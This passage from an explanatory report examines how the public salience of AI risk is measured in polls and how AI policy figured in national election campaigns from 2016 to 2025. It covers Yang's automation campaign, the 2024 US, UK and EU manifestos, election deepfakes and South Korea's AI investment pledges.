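# AI policy in national election campaigns and the public salience of AI risk

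## How attention to an issue is measured

The public salience of AI risk is how much weight voters give to serious harms from artificial intelligence compared with other issues, such as inflation, health care and war. These harms range from lost jobs and deliberate misuse to the loss of human control over AI systems. Candidates in national elections have begun to take positions on them, and pollsters have begun to ask about them. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that AI data centers, the power-hungry buildings full of computers that train or run AI systems, were a major factor for over half of voters in the American elections of 3 November 2026. AP (2026) reported from the same joint survey that most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. Both findings can be true because the first question measures whether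 an issue was a major factor for voters, while the second measures which issue they rank first.

### Concern, salience and the vote

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when a pollster asks about it directly. A person can be very worried about many issues at once. Salience, however, is an issue's importance relative to other issues. Voters have limited time and attention, so those who start caring more about one issue may care less about others, according to Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research. For example, a summer of wildfires can lower crime's ranking among voters' concerns even if nothing about crime has changed.

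Even when voters pay attention to AI, the issue affects the vote only if it leads some of them to choose a different candidate, or to turn out when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, calls the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. One source of confusion is that "salience" can mean either an issue's importance to individuals or the attention it gets from politicians and other important actors, two senses that *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* separates. It is clearer to call the attention candidates give an issue "campaign attention" and to use "salience" only for its importance to voters.

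A simple model of voting shows how worry can fail to reach the ballot. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the standard version. A voter has a preferred position S on each issue, and a candidate has a position Q. The voter takes the gap between the two on every issue, multiplies it by the weight b that the issue carries for her, and adds up the results:

distance = b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …, where b₁ + b₂ + … = 1

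The voter prefers the candidate with the smaller total. Wlezien's version also lets the gaps count non-linearly and allows for other influences. The weights are salience in its strict sense, and because they sum to one, AI can gain weight only if something else loses it. Even a heavy weight on AI has no effect on her choice if both candidates are equally far from her on the issue, since the two terms cancel, or if she doesn't know where they stand. A loyal partisan may not compare the candidates this way at all.

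It is doubtful that people give more weight to the issues they call important. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, looked for this extra weight in American survey data from 1979 and 1980 and found none. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, used much more data, from election surveys between 1980 and 2008 that asked people to place themselves and the presidential candidates on issue scales and to rate each issue's personal importance. They ran 48 tests of whether closeness to a candidate on an issue mattered more to people who rated the issue as more important. In 8 tests it did, by a statistically significant amount, while chance alone would produce two or three such results. On average, closeness counted for about five percentage points more among people who gave the issue a high rating.

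They then ran an experiment in which 743 Americans each chose between two invented presidential candidates five times. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's party, background and positions on five issues. The respondents had rated the importance of those issues a week earlier. A high rating did not reliably give any of the five issues more weight in respondents' choices, while sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chances of being chosen by about 22 percentage points.

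These 48 estimates are noisy, and most lean in the expected direction. Leeper and Robison also concede that their fixed set of issues may have left out the ones respondents cared about most. Still, a voter saying that an issue matters to her is weak evidence that it affected her vote.

For whole electorates, however, Dennison and Kriesi (2023) argue in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape* that changes in public salience drove the upheavals in European election results this century, and that salience mostly shapes what parties talk about rather than the reverse. Both findings can hold. Salience can affect elections through issue ownership, the public's habit of trusting one party more than its rival on a given issue. If immigration is on people's minds, the party they trust on it gains, even if nobody has compared the parties' positions. Good Authority notes that small groups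 who care intensely about one subject can also shape policy by writing to officials, giving money and protesting, even where few votes change.

### Four ways to ask

The oldest measure is the open-ended question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents aren't given a list, so those who answer "AI" already had the subject in mind. Wlezien objects that whether people call something a problem depends on both its importance and how badly things are going. Someone may care a great deal about national security and never mention it in a peaceful year. He found that Americans named economic problems more often when the economy weakened. Answers about one issue also depend on all the others, so mentions of AI could double because a war ended. Changing "problem" to "issue" barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011),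 in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings produced strikingly similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

The words "this country" and "today" matter too. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 906 American adults one of four versions of the question in September 2009, during a severe economic slump.

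| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing that nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey of 1,005 adults two months later produced a similar contrast, with 2% naming the environment in response to the usual wording and 21% in response to the fourth. The danger that AI escapes human control is likewise global, mostly in the future and perhaps preventable, so the usual question probably understates how seriously people take it. The usual question still has merit, because an election is a choice about this country today, and the fourth wording strongly steers respondents away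 from present problems.

Unprompted percentages also depend on how finely the researchers sort the answers. In American surveys between 2023 and 2025, WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted individual terms, and the most common one, "inflation", came from only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents. A few percent for AI would be a fairly high share among individual terms but a very small one compared with a broad heading such as "the economy". An answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" could be counted under AI or the economy.

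The second instrument is a forced choice from a list. Its best-known controversy followed the 2004 US presidential election, when 22% of voters in the exit poll picked "moral values" from seven options, more than picked any other. Pew Research Center's *Moral Values* (2004) tested the effect of the list by splitting a sample of 1,209 voters in two. Half chose from the same list, and 27% of them picked moral values. The other half answered in their own words, and 14% of them gave an answer that fit that category. The share naming the economy was also lower without the list, at 12% compared with 21%, while the share naming Iraq was nearly the same.

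The lower figure may not be the more accurate one, and Moore's *Moral Values Important in the 2004 Exit Polls* gives arguments on both sides. Gary Langer, then director of polling at ABC, objected that the list was misleading because six of its options were concrete issues and the seventh, moral values, was not. Howard Schuman, a sociologist who studied question wording, replied that people who have to come up with their own answer tend to repeat whatever they last heard on the news. When he and a colleague asked Americans to name the most important events of the past half-century, hardly anyone mentioned the invention of the computer, but it was the most common choice when a later poll listed it as an option. Schuman thought a list was fairer, provided it included all the main issues. That condition is hard to apply to a new issue like AI, because nobody can choose AI if the list omits it,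 but including it may prompt people who hadn't been thinking about it.

To get importance ratings, pollsters ask about issues one at a time. Gallup (2018) asked whether an issue would be "extremely important, very important, moderately important or not that important" to people's vote for Congress. Respondents can call every issue very important, and many come close. Pew Research Center (2016) found eight issues that between 63% and 84% of registered voters called very important. In Pew Research Center (2012), 87% said this of the economy and 83% of jobs. If 60% of voters called AI "very important" to their vote, it would therefore rank behind all eight issues from 2016. Ratings are more useful when a pollster asks about the same issues repeatedly. In 2008, 77% called energy policy very important, but by 2012 it was near the bottom of the list.

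Finally, exit polls survey people who have voted or are voting. The name is now slightly misleading because so many Americans vote early or by post. Under the 2026 plan described by AP (2026), the research firm SSRS would interview about 75,000 voters in all 50 states before polls closed, mostly online or by phone, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states. *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed* (Agiesta, 2025) explains that researchers finally weight the answers to match the official result. This corrects the poll's figures for how many people voted for each candidate, but it can't correct the figures for voters' reasons in the same way, because no official count of reasons exists.

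Exit polls have room for few questions. Under the system in use in 2024, a group of news organizations jointly chose about 25 questions (NBC News, 2024), so editors partly decided whether voters could express a view on a new subject. Exit polls also use the question formats described above and share their biases. CBS News (2026) reported that the economy ranked first in 2026 when voters picked from a list, while roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor in their vote and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The first result comes from a forced choice and the other two from importance ratings, so their percentages are not comparable even though they come from the same survey.

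A voter who calls an issue "a major factor" is giving their own account of a decision that may have had other causes. After the 2018 congressional elections, people who explained their vote in their own words mostly named a party or the president, according to IVN's *In The Midterm U.S. House Elections, Policies Took a Backseat to Partisanship*. In 2026 most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, but CBS News found that they still voted predominantly for Republicans.

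The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) relies on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which opponents of data centers favored the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link held after adjusting for partisanship, ideology and demographics, which makes an effect plausible. But people who already like a candidate often adopt the candidate's positions, and a single survey cannot show which came first, so a claim that an issue decided an election needs stronger evidence.

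### An invented electorate

Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 800 rate the importance of AI at 7 out of 10 and 200 rate it at 4. Each voter also rates one other issue at 9: the cost of living for 500 voters, the state of democracy for 300, and immigration for 200. Nobody rates anything else above 6.

Polls can correctly find both that AI is important to 80% of voters and that no voter considers it the top issue. The first result comes from counting everyone who scores AI's importance at 7 or more, and the second from asking voters to name their single most important issue.

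If prices then settle, the 500 cost-of-living voters might lower their rating of that issue from 9 to 5. If 400 of them rated AI a 7, the share of voters whose top issue is AI would rise from 0% to 40%, even though no voter had changed her mind about AI.

The vote is a separate matter again. Go back to before prices settled and take a voter who weighs three issues: the cost of living at 9, AI at 7 and health care at 4. Dividing each score by the total of 20 gives weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Candidate A is three steps closer to her than candidate B on AI, B is three steps closer on the cost of living, and they tie on health care. A's advantage is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 and B's is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so she votes for B, against her own view on AI. Had the candidates agreed on the cost of living, AI would have decided her vote without being her top issue. (Turning ratings into weights like this is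 a convenience. Leeper and Robison's results are a reason not to trust it with real voters.)

### Counting what campaigns talk about

Campaign attention to an issue is the share of platforms, speeches, debates and advertisements that deals with it. For party platforms, or manifestos, researchers usually split the text into short statements, assign each to a topic and report the topic's share of the total. If the topic scheme is old, it may have no category for AI, and researchers may have to count statements about AI under technology. Searching for keywords is quicker, but it counts a passing mention of AI in a list of promising industries and misses a paragraph that uses "automation" or "deepfakes" instead. Platforms are long and few voters read them, so a sentence on AI may be there only because one committee member pushed for it.

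Researchers can measure attention to an issue in debates by counting the questions about it or the minutes candidates spend on it. Moderators choose most of the questions, so the number of questions largely reflects journalists' priorities. A candidate's unprompted mention of AI is better evidence of the campaign's priorities.

Commercial firms log when and where each television advertisement runs and estimate its cost, and coders then note which issues it mentions. AI's share can differ sharply depending on whether one counts separate advertisements, broadcasts or dollars, because a campaign may make one advertisement about AI and show it thousands of times. Researchers also cannot infer an advertisement's subject from its sponsor's interests. A group funded with AI money can pay for an advertisement about immigration, which counts as AI-related spending but does not show campaign attention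 to AI. For online advertising, researchers rely heavily on the platforms' public archives, and each platform sets its own rules for what counts as political.

### American terms and kinds of AI harm

A midterm is the election halfway through a president's four-year term, when Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. A primary is the vote that selects a party's candidate for a later election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. Pre-emption, in this report, means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on AI.

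A survey question about "AI" can combine two very different kinds of fear. Everyday harms include losing a job, being defrauded with a cloned voice, or paying more for electricity because of a nearby data center. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A voter can care about one and dismiss the other, and the reasons people give help to separate them. When respondents to a survey described in The Conversation explained their views on data centers, 28% raised environmental damage, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, the only one of these answers that might include a fear of catastrophe.

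## Election campaigns up to 2024

Before 2023, AI came up in national campaigns mainly as a threat to jobs. In France's 2017 presidential election, the Socialist candidate Benoît Hamon proposed a tax on robots and a universal income, arguing that machines would leave less paid work. He won 6.4% of the vote in the first round. Hillary Clinton nearly raised the subject in the 2016 US campaign. In her memoir *What Happened* (2017), she wrote that her visits to Silicon Valley left her increasingly alarmed about AI. Her staff dreaded her talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and she later wondered whether she should have done so.

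### Andrew Yang's campaign on automation

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, entered the race for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination in November 2017 and built his campaign around job losses from automation. He argued that automation had already destroyed about four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in the Midwestern states that decided the 2016 election, and that the resulting anger had helped elect Donald Trump. He predicted that software would next replace truck drivers, call-center staff and shop workers, and that retraining would not help most of them.

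His main proposal was the "Freedom Dividend", a payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult. A 10% value-added tax would have covered much of the cost, and people on some welfare programs would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend. He also wanted to create a federal department of technology and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

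Yang never rose above the low single digits in national polling averages, but his polling and his large number of small donors qualified him for seven of the eight televised debates before the New Hampshire primary. He outlasted Kamala Harris and Cory Booker, both sitting senators. He won about 5% of the first count in the Iowa caucuses and 2.8% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary on 11 February 2020, and withdrew that night.

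Yang's rivals discussed job losses from automation, but none of the leading candidates adopted his proposed basic income. At the October 2019 debate in Ohio, a moderator asked several candidates what they would do about those losses. Bernie Sanders offered a federal job guarantee. Elizabeth Warren disputed the premise and said that bad trade policy was the main reason for lost jobs. Julián Castro was open to a pilot of basic income, and Tulsi Gabbard spoke well of the idea. Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, had already proposed a tax on companies that replaced workers with machines, shortly before he dropped out. Congress sent cash to most Americans within weeks of Yang's withdrawal, but it did so because of the pandemic.

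Yang's vote share doesn't measure how many Americans voted on AI, since some of his supporters surely cared more about the cash payments he proposed, or his being an outsider, than about his forecast that truck drivers would lose their jobs. His campaign does show that a candidate with very few votes can get a subject onto a debate stage. The AI risk he campaigned on was job loss, and catastrophic AI risk played almost no part in the race.

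### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and experts' warnings about AI became much more prominent the following spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, Elon Musk, and Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate. No major developer announced a pause in response.

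In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed this one, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The March letter had warned of everyday harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, as well as the loss of human control, and had made a specific demand. The May statement named only extinction and made no specific demand, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign.

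Governments acted unusually quickly on AI in 2023. In July seven American companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden on testing and security. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Two days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test such models. In December European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which included extra duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models.

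Harris, by then vice president, represented the United States in London that week. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity but argued that "existential" should also cover harms to individuals, such as an elderly man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

Biden, Harris and Sunak all entered 2024 with records on AI but made little use of them in their campaigns.

### What the American parties promised

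Trump made the most concrete AI promise of the American race. At a rally in late 2023, he pledged to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (Defense One, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the repeal in its July 2024 platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

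That passage is two sentences and 37 words long. Gradient Flow's blog post *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform* puts the whole Republican platform at a little over 5,000 words, so the passage makes up about 0.7% of it. The paragraph just above it, on cryptocurrency, has 48 words. The platform opens with twenty promises, including canceling the electric vehicle mandate and keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, but none mentions AI.

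GZERO Media noted at the time that the Republican platform did not explain what was wrong with the order. The order's effects had been fairly modest by then. According to Defense One, it had led to guidance on how federal agencies should use AI in high-risk areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs. The health rule is probably closest to what the party meant by left-wing ideas.

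Adam Thierer, a critic of the order and a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Biden had provoked the attack. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that so much unilateral action "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing momentum for a bipartisan law. The timing fits Thierer's account, since Trump attacked the order within weeks. But two Democratic and two Republican senators still published a joint plan for AI legislation in May 2024, more than six months after the order, and it is far from clear that Congress would have passed a major law if Biden had not issued it.

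The Democratic platform was about eight times as long, at more than 41,000 words by Gradient Flow's count. It also contained much more about AI, though counts differ. GZERO Media found three mentions. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) referred to seven paragraphs and quoted several lines that are missing from GZERO Media's three, so the higher figure is the better one. If those paragraphs averaged 100 words, AI took up about 1.7% of the document. Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that technology policy was not a major priority in the 92-page platform.

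Democrats promised to invest in the new AI Safety Institute to develop tools and benchmarks for "evaluating dangerous capabilities". They wanted workers to have a voice in how employers use AI and a fair share of the gains. They also promised to fund AI research and the military use of AI, and to ban AI voice impersonations. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding safety laws, welcomed the tone but complained that nearly everything except the impersonation ban lacked a means of enforcement, including the institute's guidelines, which were voluntary.

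The complaint is a fair reading of the text. The center had weaker support for its claim that the party was "clearly aware" that advanced AI could cause catastrophic damage. It cited a question that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had asked at a forum about engineered pathogens, and a remark by Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, that even a one-in-a-thousand risk of human extinction deserves attention. Both men followed the subject closely, so their comments are weak evidence of what the party as a whole believed. The center also cited a June 2024 poll in which 75% of voters preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. That wording favored the cautious answer, and the question did not measure how much AI mattered to voters compared with other issues.

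The Democratic platform is poor evidence of Harris's own priorities. Tech Policy Press noted that the party had finalized it in July, before Biden withdrew, and delegates ratified it in August with her as the nominee.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. He had promised to do so during the campaign, but the promise drew almost no debate.

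### Debates and speeches

AI first came up in the debates of the 2024 presidential cycle in August 2023, at the first Republican primary debate. Chris Christie insulted the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy by saying he had heard enough from a man who sounded like ChatGPT.

The moderators asked no questions about AI in the three televised general election debates, two between the presidential candidates and one between their running mates. Harris mentioned it about thirteen minutes into her debate with Trump on 10 September 2024, according to the transcript in Rev's *Harris vs Trump Presidential Debate*. When David Muir of ABC asked why the Biden administration had kept some of Trump's tariffs, she accused Trump of selling China American chips that helped it modernize its military, and said that the United States should invest in its own technology "so that we win the race on AI, on quantum computing".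 Trump replied that China had bought its chips from Taiwan and that America hardly made chips anymore. He moved on to immigration within a few sentences, and the moderators then turned to abortion.

*Kamala Harris attacks Donald Trump's tech trade plan during the debate* (Brice, 2024) reported that the discussion lasted only a few seconds. Roll Call's *Debate* (2024) counted 17,400 words over the evening, 11 of them (0.06%) in Harris's clause on AI and quantum computing.

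Harris brought up AI in the debate without being asked, so her remark is fair evidence that her campaign's priority was competition with China. At the Democratic convention three weeks earlier, she had said that she would make sure America led the world "on space and artificial intelligence", followed by the same line about winning the competition for the 21st century that she used in the debate. Neither passage included the risks she had described in London. Trump did not mention AI in his convention speech, according to GZERO Media, although he spoke at length about beating China economically.

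The biggest American debate of 2024 about catastrophic AI risk was over a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and other extreme harm. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, five weeks before the presidential election. It did not become an issue in the national race.

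### Gallup's list of 22 issues

For its *2024 Presidential Election Fall Benchmark* (2024), Gallup telephoned 1,023 adults, 941 of them registered voters, between 16 and 28 September, while California was waiting for Newsom's decision. Interviewers asked how important the candidates' positions on each of 22 issues would be to respondents' votes for president. The list, which interviewers described as issues "that will probably be discussed in this year's presidential election campaign", did not include AI.

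The wording helps explain why AI was left out, because Gallup was choosing issues that it expected the candidates to discuss. The omission is therefore evidence of how professional pollsters saw the campaign about six weeks before the vote, and they were right. Low public interest did not keep an issue off the list. Transgender rights came last, with only 38% of registered voters calling the candidates' positions extremely or very important, but Gallup included the subject because the campaigns were clearly going to fight about it. Space was not much of an obstacle either. Gallup asked only half of the sample about each of 18 of the 22 issues, and it could easily have added a nineteenth.

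Because Gallup did not ask about AI, the poll does not show how voters would have rated it. A majority might well have called it important, since at least half of registered voters said so of 21 of the 22 issues on the list. The figure was 90% for the economy and 50% for climate change, which ranked second from last. Some voters who cared about AI may also have had it in mind when they answered about the economy or relations with China, the two topics under which Harris had placed it.

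### The British election of July 2024

British parties wrote more about AI than American ones and disagreed about it more visibly. In *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, Tucker (2024) compared the manifestos and found pledges on AI in nearly all of them, whereas the subject was almost absent from the 2019 election. Gent (2024) covered much of the same material in *Manifesto Review*, with more attention to work. The table draws on both.

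| Party | Rules and safeguards | Uses and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Binding rules for companies with the most powerful models; a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes; negotiation over surveillance technology at work | AI-enabled hospital scanners; fewer planning barriers to data centers; a National Data Library |
| Conservatives | Protection and payment for creative workers | More computing power; AI for police and hospitals; twice as many civil servants with AI skills |
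| Liberal Democrats | One framework across sectors, in step with other countries; citizens' assemblies on government use of AI | AI to raise productivity and save health service staff time |
| Greens | A precautionary approach, aligned with Europe and UNESCO; a right to appeal management decisions | Little |
| Scottish National Party | Open, ethical and transparent use in the public sector | Priority for AI research and investment |
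| Democratic Unionists | Stronger rules against deepfakes and other threats to democracy; opposition to developers scraping books and art | AI for economic growth |
| Reform UK, Plaid Cymru, Sinn Féin | None | None |

Sunak's Conservatives compared AI to steam power. They still claimed leadership in AI safety, but presented it alongside faster innovation and proposed no new duties for developers. The Workers Party, on the far left, promised to watch AI "with great attention" but said it was too early for a specific policy.

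Labour's promise was the closest to the expert warnings of 2023. The party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This regulation would cover frontier models, where the signers of the extinction statement thought the worst danger lay, and would replace the previous year's voluntary commitments with law. The promise didn't name the danger or describe the rules. Gent said it was unclear how the regulation would work and called the promise perhaps the most consequential of the manifesto's vague ones.

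Labour won a majority on 4 July large enough to pass almost any bill. In the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out the new government's program, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but they listed no AI bill. They later talked about consulting first, then about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. By the end of 2025 they had not published a bill. Labour kept its smaller promise through the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025, which made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without consent.

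Neither result is much evidence of what British voters wanted. Tucker thought AI pledges were unlikely to be anyone's priority. He also read the variety of the manifestos as a sign that the "panic" around AI was subsiding, though a reader who took the 2023 warnings seriously could draw a gloomier conclusion from the same documents. Within a year of the extinction statement, the parties said a lot about scanners, artists and the civil service, but only Labour's sentence was about the systems the statement's signers had warned of.

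According to Gent, the early election also forced the House of Commons science and technology committee to rush out the final report of its inquiry into AI governance before disbanding. The committee had concluded that nobody can reliably explain how AI "black boxes" reach their results, so the next government should concentrate on checking those results. Gent did not find that argument in any of the manifestos.

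### The European Parliament election and what manifesto studies show

The European Union held its parliamentary election in June 2024, a month before the British vote. The outgoing Parliament had approved the AI Act in March by 523 votes to 46. The parties could have argued over how to apply it or claimed credit for passing it.

AI was "not a prominent campaign issue" for European parties, according to CAIS's *New Issue, Old Topics* (2025). Anne Goldmann of CAIS, a German institute for internet research, and Kristina Weissenbach of the University of Duisburg-Essen read the manifestos of the main European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. Parties on the left wrote about regulation and the effects on society, while parties on the right wrote about economic opportunity. Most agreed on principles such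 as transparency and human-centered governance. Goldmann and Weissenbach concluded that positions on AI followed existing ideological divisions without changing them. Their study was qualitative, so it shows how the parties framed AI but gives no percentage to compare with the American platforms.

The Dutch election of November 2023, held between the extinction statement and the 2024 campaigns, was similar. *AI governance in the spotlight*, a study of that election, coded all the parties' manifestos by hand. Most parties put little emphasis on AI, and most of their proposals responded to problems that had already occurred. In one notorious case, the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Parties writing AI policy after such a scandal will naturally start with government algorithms. They will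 tend to leave out catastrophic AI risk if they are reacting to past problems, because it has not yet produced a comparable scandal.

Guglielmo's *Common Good or Good for Commodities* describes a far larger collection of manifesto text, a database called DigAIpo+. It contains 38,356 quasi-sentences about digital technology and AI. Quasi-sentences are the short statements that manifesto researchers count. People and machine-learning models together coded each one on eight variables, including its digital topic, whether it proposes a change or defends the status quo, and how central the issue is to it. AI is one topic among others such as cybersecurity, platforms and data governance, so the total is not a count of statements about AI. The coding could be used to compute that count and to distinguish serious proposals from passing boasts about innovation.

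The best large count so far comes from parliaments. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between 2023 and 2026, and used a language model, whose coding they validated, to classify those about AI and work. Attention rose over the period, but such speeches still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Parliaments have to deal with whatever bills come before them, so this measures governing more than campaigning, and it leaves out speeches about AI that don't touch on work. The count is still useful for comparison, because by 2026 legislators had seen three more years of AI progress than the Dutch parties had when they wrote their manifestos, yet they still rarely spoke about the aspect of AI that most directly affects voters.

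Chueri and Törnberg also sorted the responses that politicians proposed:

| Proposed response to AI's effect on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Support for adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income | 2.3% |

Yang's proposed cash payments belong in the last row. He had expected automation to make them unavoidable, but legislators hardly mentioned them when they began to discuss AI and work. The little support for compensation came almost entirely from the left. Radical right members of parliament mostly presented AI as an opportunity, as mainstream conservatives did. This is perhaps surprising, since earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. The radical left was the only party family whose main response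 was to restrict the technology, while Greens were evenly divided between regulating it and supporting it.

Chueri and Törnberg found that, even after accounting for party family, country and year, governing parties were more inclined to call AI an opportunity and opposition parties to call it a threat. Labour's retreat from its manifesto promise after moving from opposition to government fits this pattern, though one case can't confirm it.

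### Fake voices and fake pictures

Most reporting on AI and the 2024 elections covered the use of AI to make and forge campaign material, rather than AI policy. *After being outmaneuvered by Trump on social media in 2016* (Subramanian, 2024), an AP report from May of that year, is typical. It described Democrats and Republicans racing to exploit a technology that might transform elections and perhaps threaten democracy. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described the 2024 race as one of deepfakes and robocalls, and predicted that 2026 would be the first campaign in which AI itself became a kitchen-table issue.

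Two articles are too few to represent the coverage as a whole, but lawmakers also focused on AI-generated fakes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal without the consent of the person called. By the election, about 20 states had laws on deceptive AI content in campaigns. Parties were also more willing to ban fakes than to restrict AI in other ways. The only enforceable AI measure in the Democratic platform was a ban on voice impersonations, and the only AI promise Labour enacted was its ban on explicit deepfakes.

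Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received a call that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged it, said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. In August, Donald Trump shared fake images suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift supported him. Swift endorsed Kamala Harris a few weeks later and gave the fakes as one reason for making her choice public.

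The deepfake most often said to have changed an election result spread online in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In the fake recording, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) found no good evidence that the recording had decided the election. It pointed to other explanations, including deep distrust of institutions and years of pro-Russian messaging, much of it from Slovak politicians.

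Researchers who looked for effects across whole elections mostly found little. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (Stockwell, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute in London, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made fakes or disinformation in the British campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Stockwell and his colleagues reached the same conclusion about the American election that November, but warned that the data were thin and that fakes could still damage people's trust in genuine material. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and had an obvious interest in reporting a low figure, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections.

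A count of viral fakes can't measure persuasion, and it misses what people send each other privately. Experiments can measure persuasion more directly. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, showed 5,750 Americans a made-up political scandal in different forms. The deepfake videos fooled people about as often as the same story did in text or audio, and did no more harm to their view of the politician. Still, a large share of viewers believed the videos. The results suggest that AI made fabricated scandals cheaper to produce without making them much more convincing.

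Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, came to a similar view from real cases that journalists had collected worldwide. They saw no intent to deceive in half of the 78, since many were jokes or came from campaigns that used AI openly, for example to translate a candidate's speech. They argued that the makers of most of the deceptive ones could have achieved the same thing cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a real video.

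## National elections outside the United States in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, most of the alarm about AI and elections was about forgeries, and manifestos had only a few paragraphs on AI policy. A year later, South Korea's presidential candidates competed over how much to invest in AI. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025) called AI the most important issue of the campaign. The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'* described AI's prominence as the biggest difference from earlier presidential races. Parties in Canada, Germany, Australia, Japan, Sweden and New Zealand also took positions on AI in 2025 and 2026, but AI was far less central to those campaigns.

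### South Korea's spending contest

Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's candidate and the front-runner, began his campaign in April 2025 with a visit to FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs AI chips. He promised an era of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) in AI investment, a Korean version of ChatGPT that every citizen could use for free, and at least 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. A month earlier, he had proposed a "Korean Nvidia" that would be 30% publicly owned, so that the state would depend less on taxes.

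His conservative opponents also promised large investments. Han Dong-hoon, who was seeking the People Power Party's nomination, promised 200 trillion won. Kim Moon-soo, who won the nomination, promised a 100 trillion won fund for AI startups and training for 200,000 AI professionals. Lee Jun-seok of the small Reform Party criticized the big investment plans and preferred looser regulation and better rewards for researchers.

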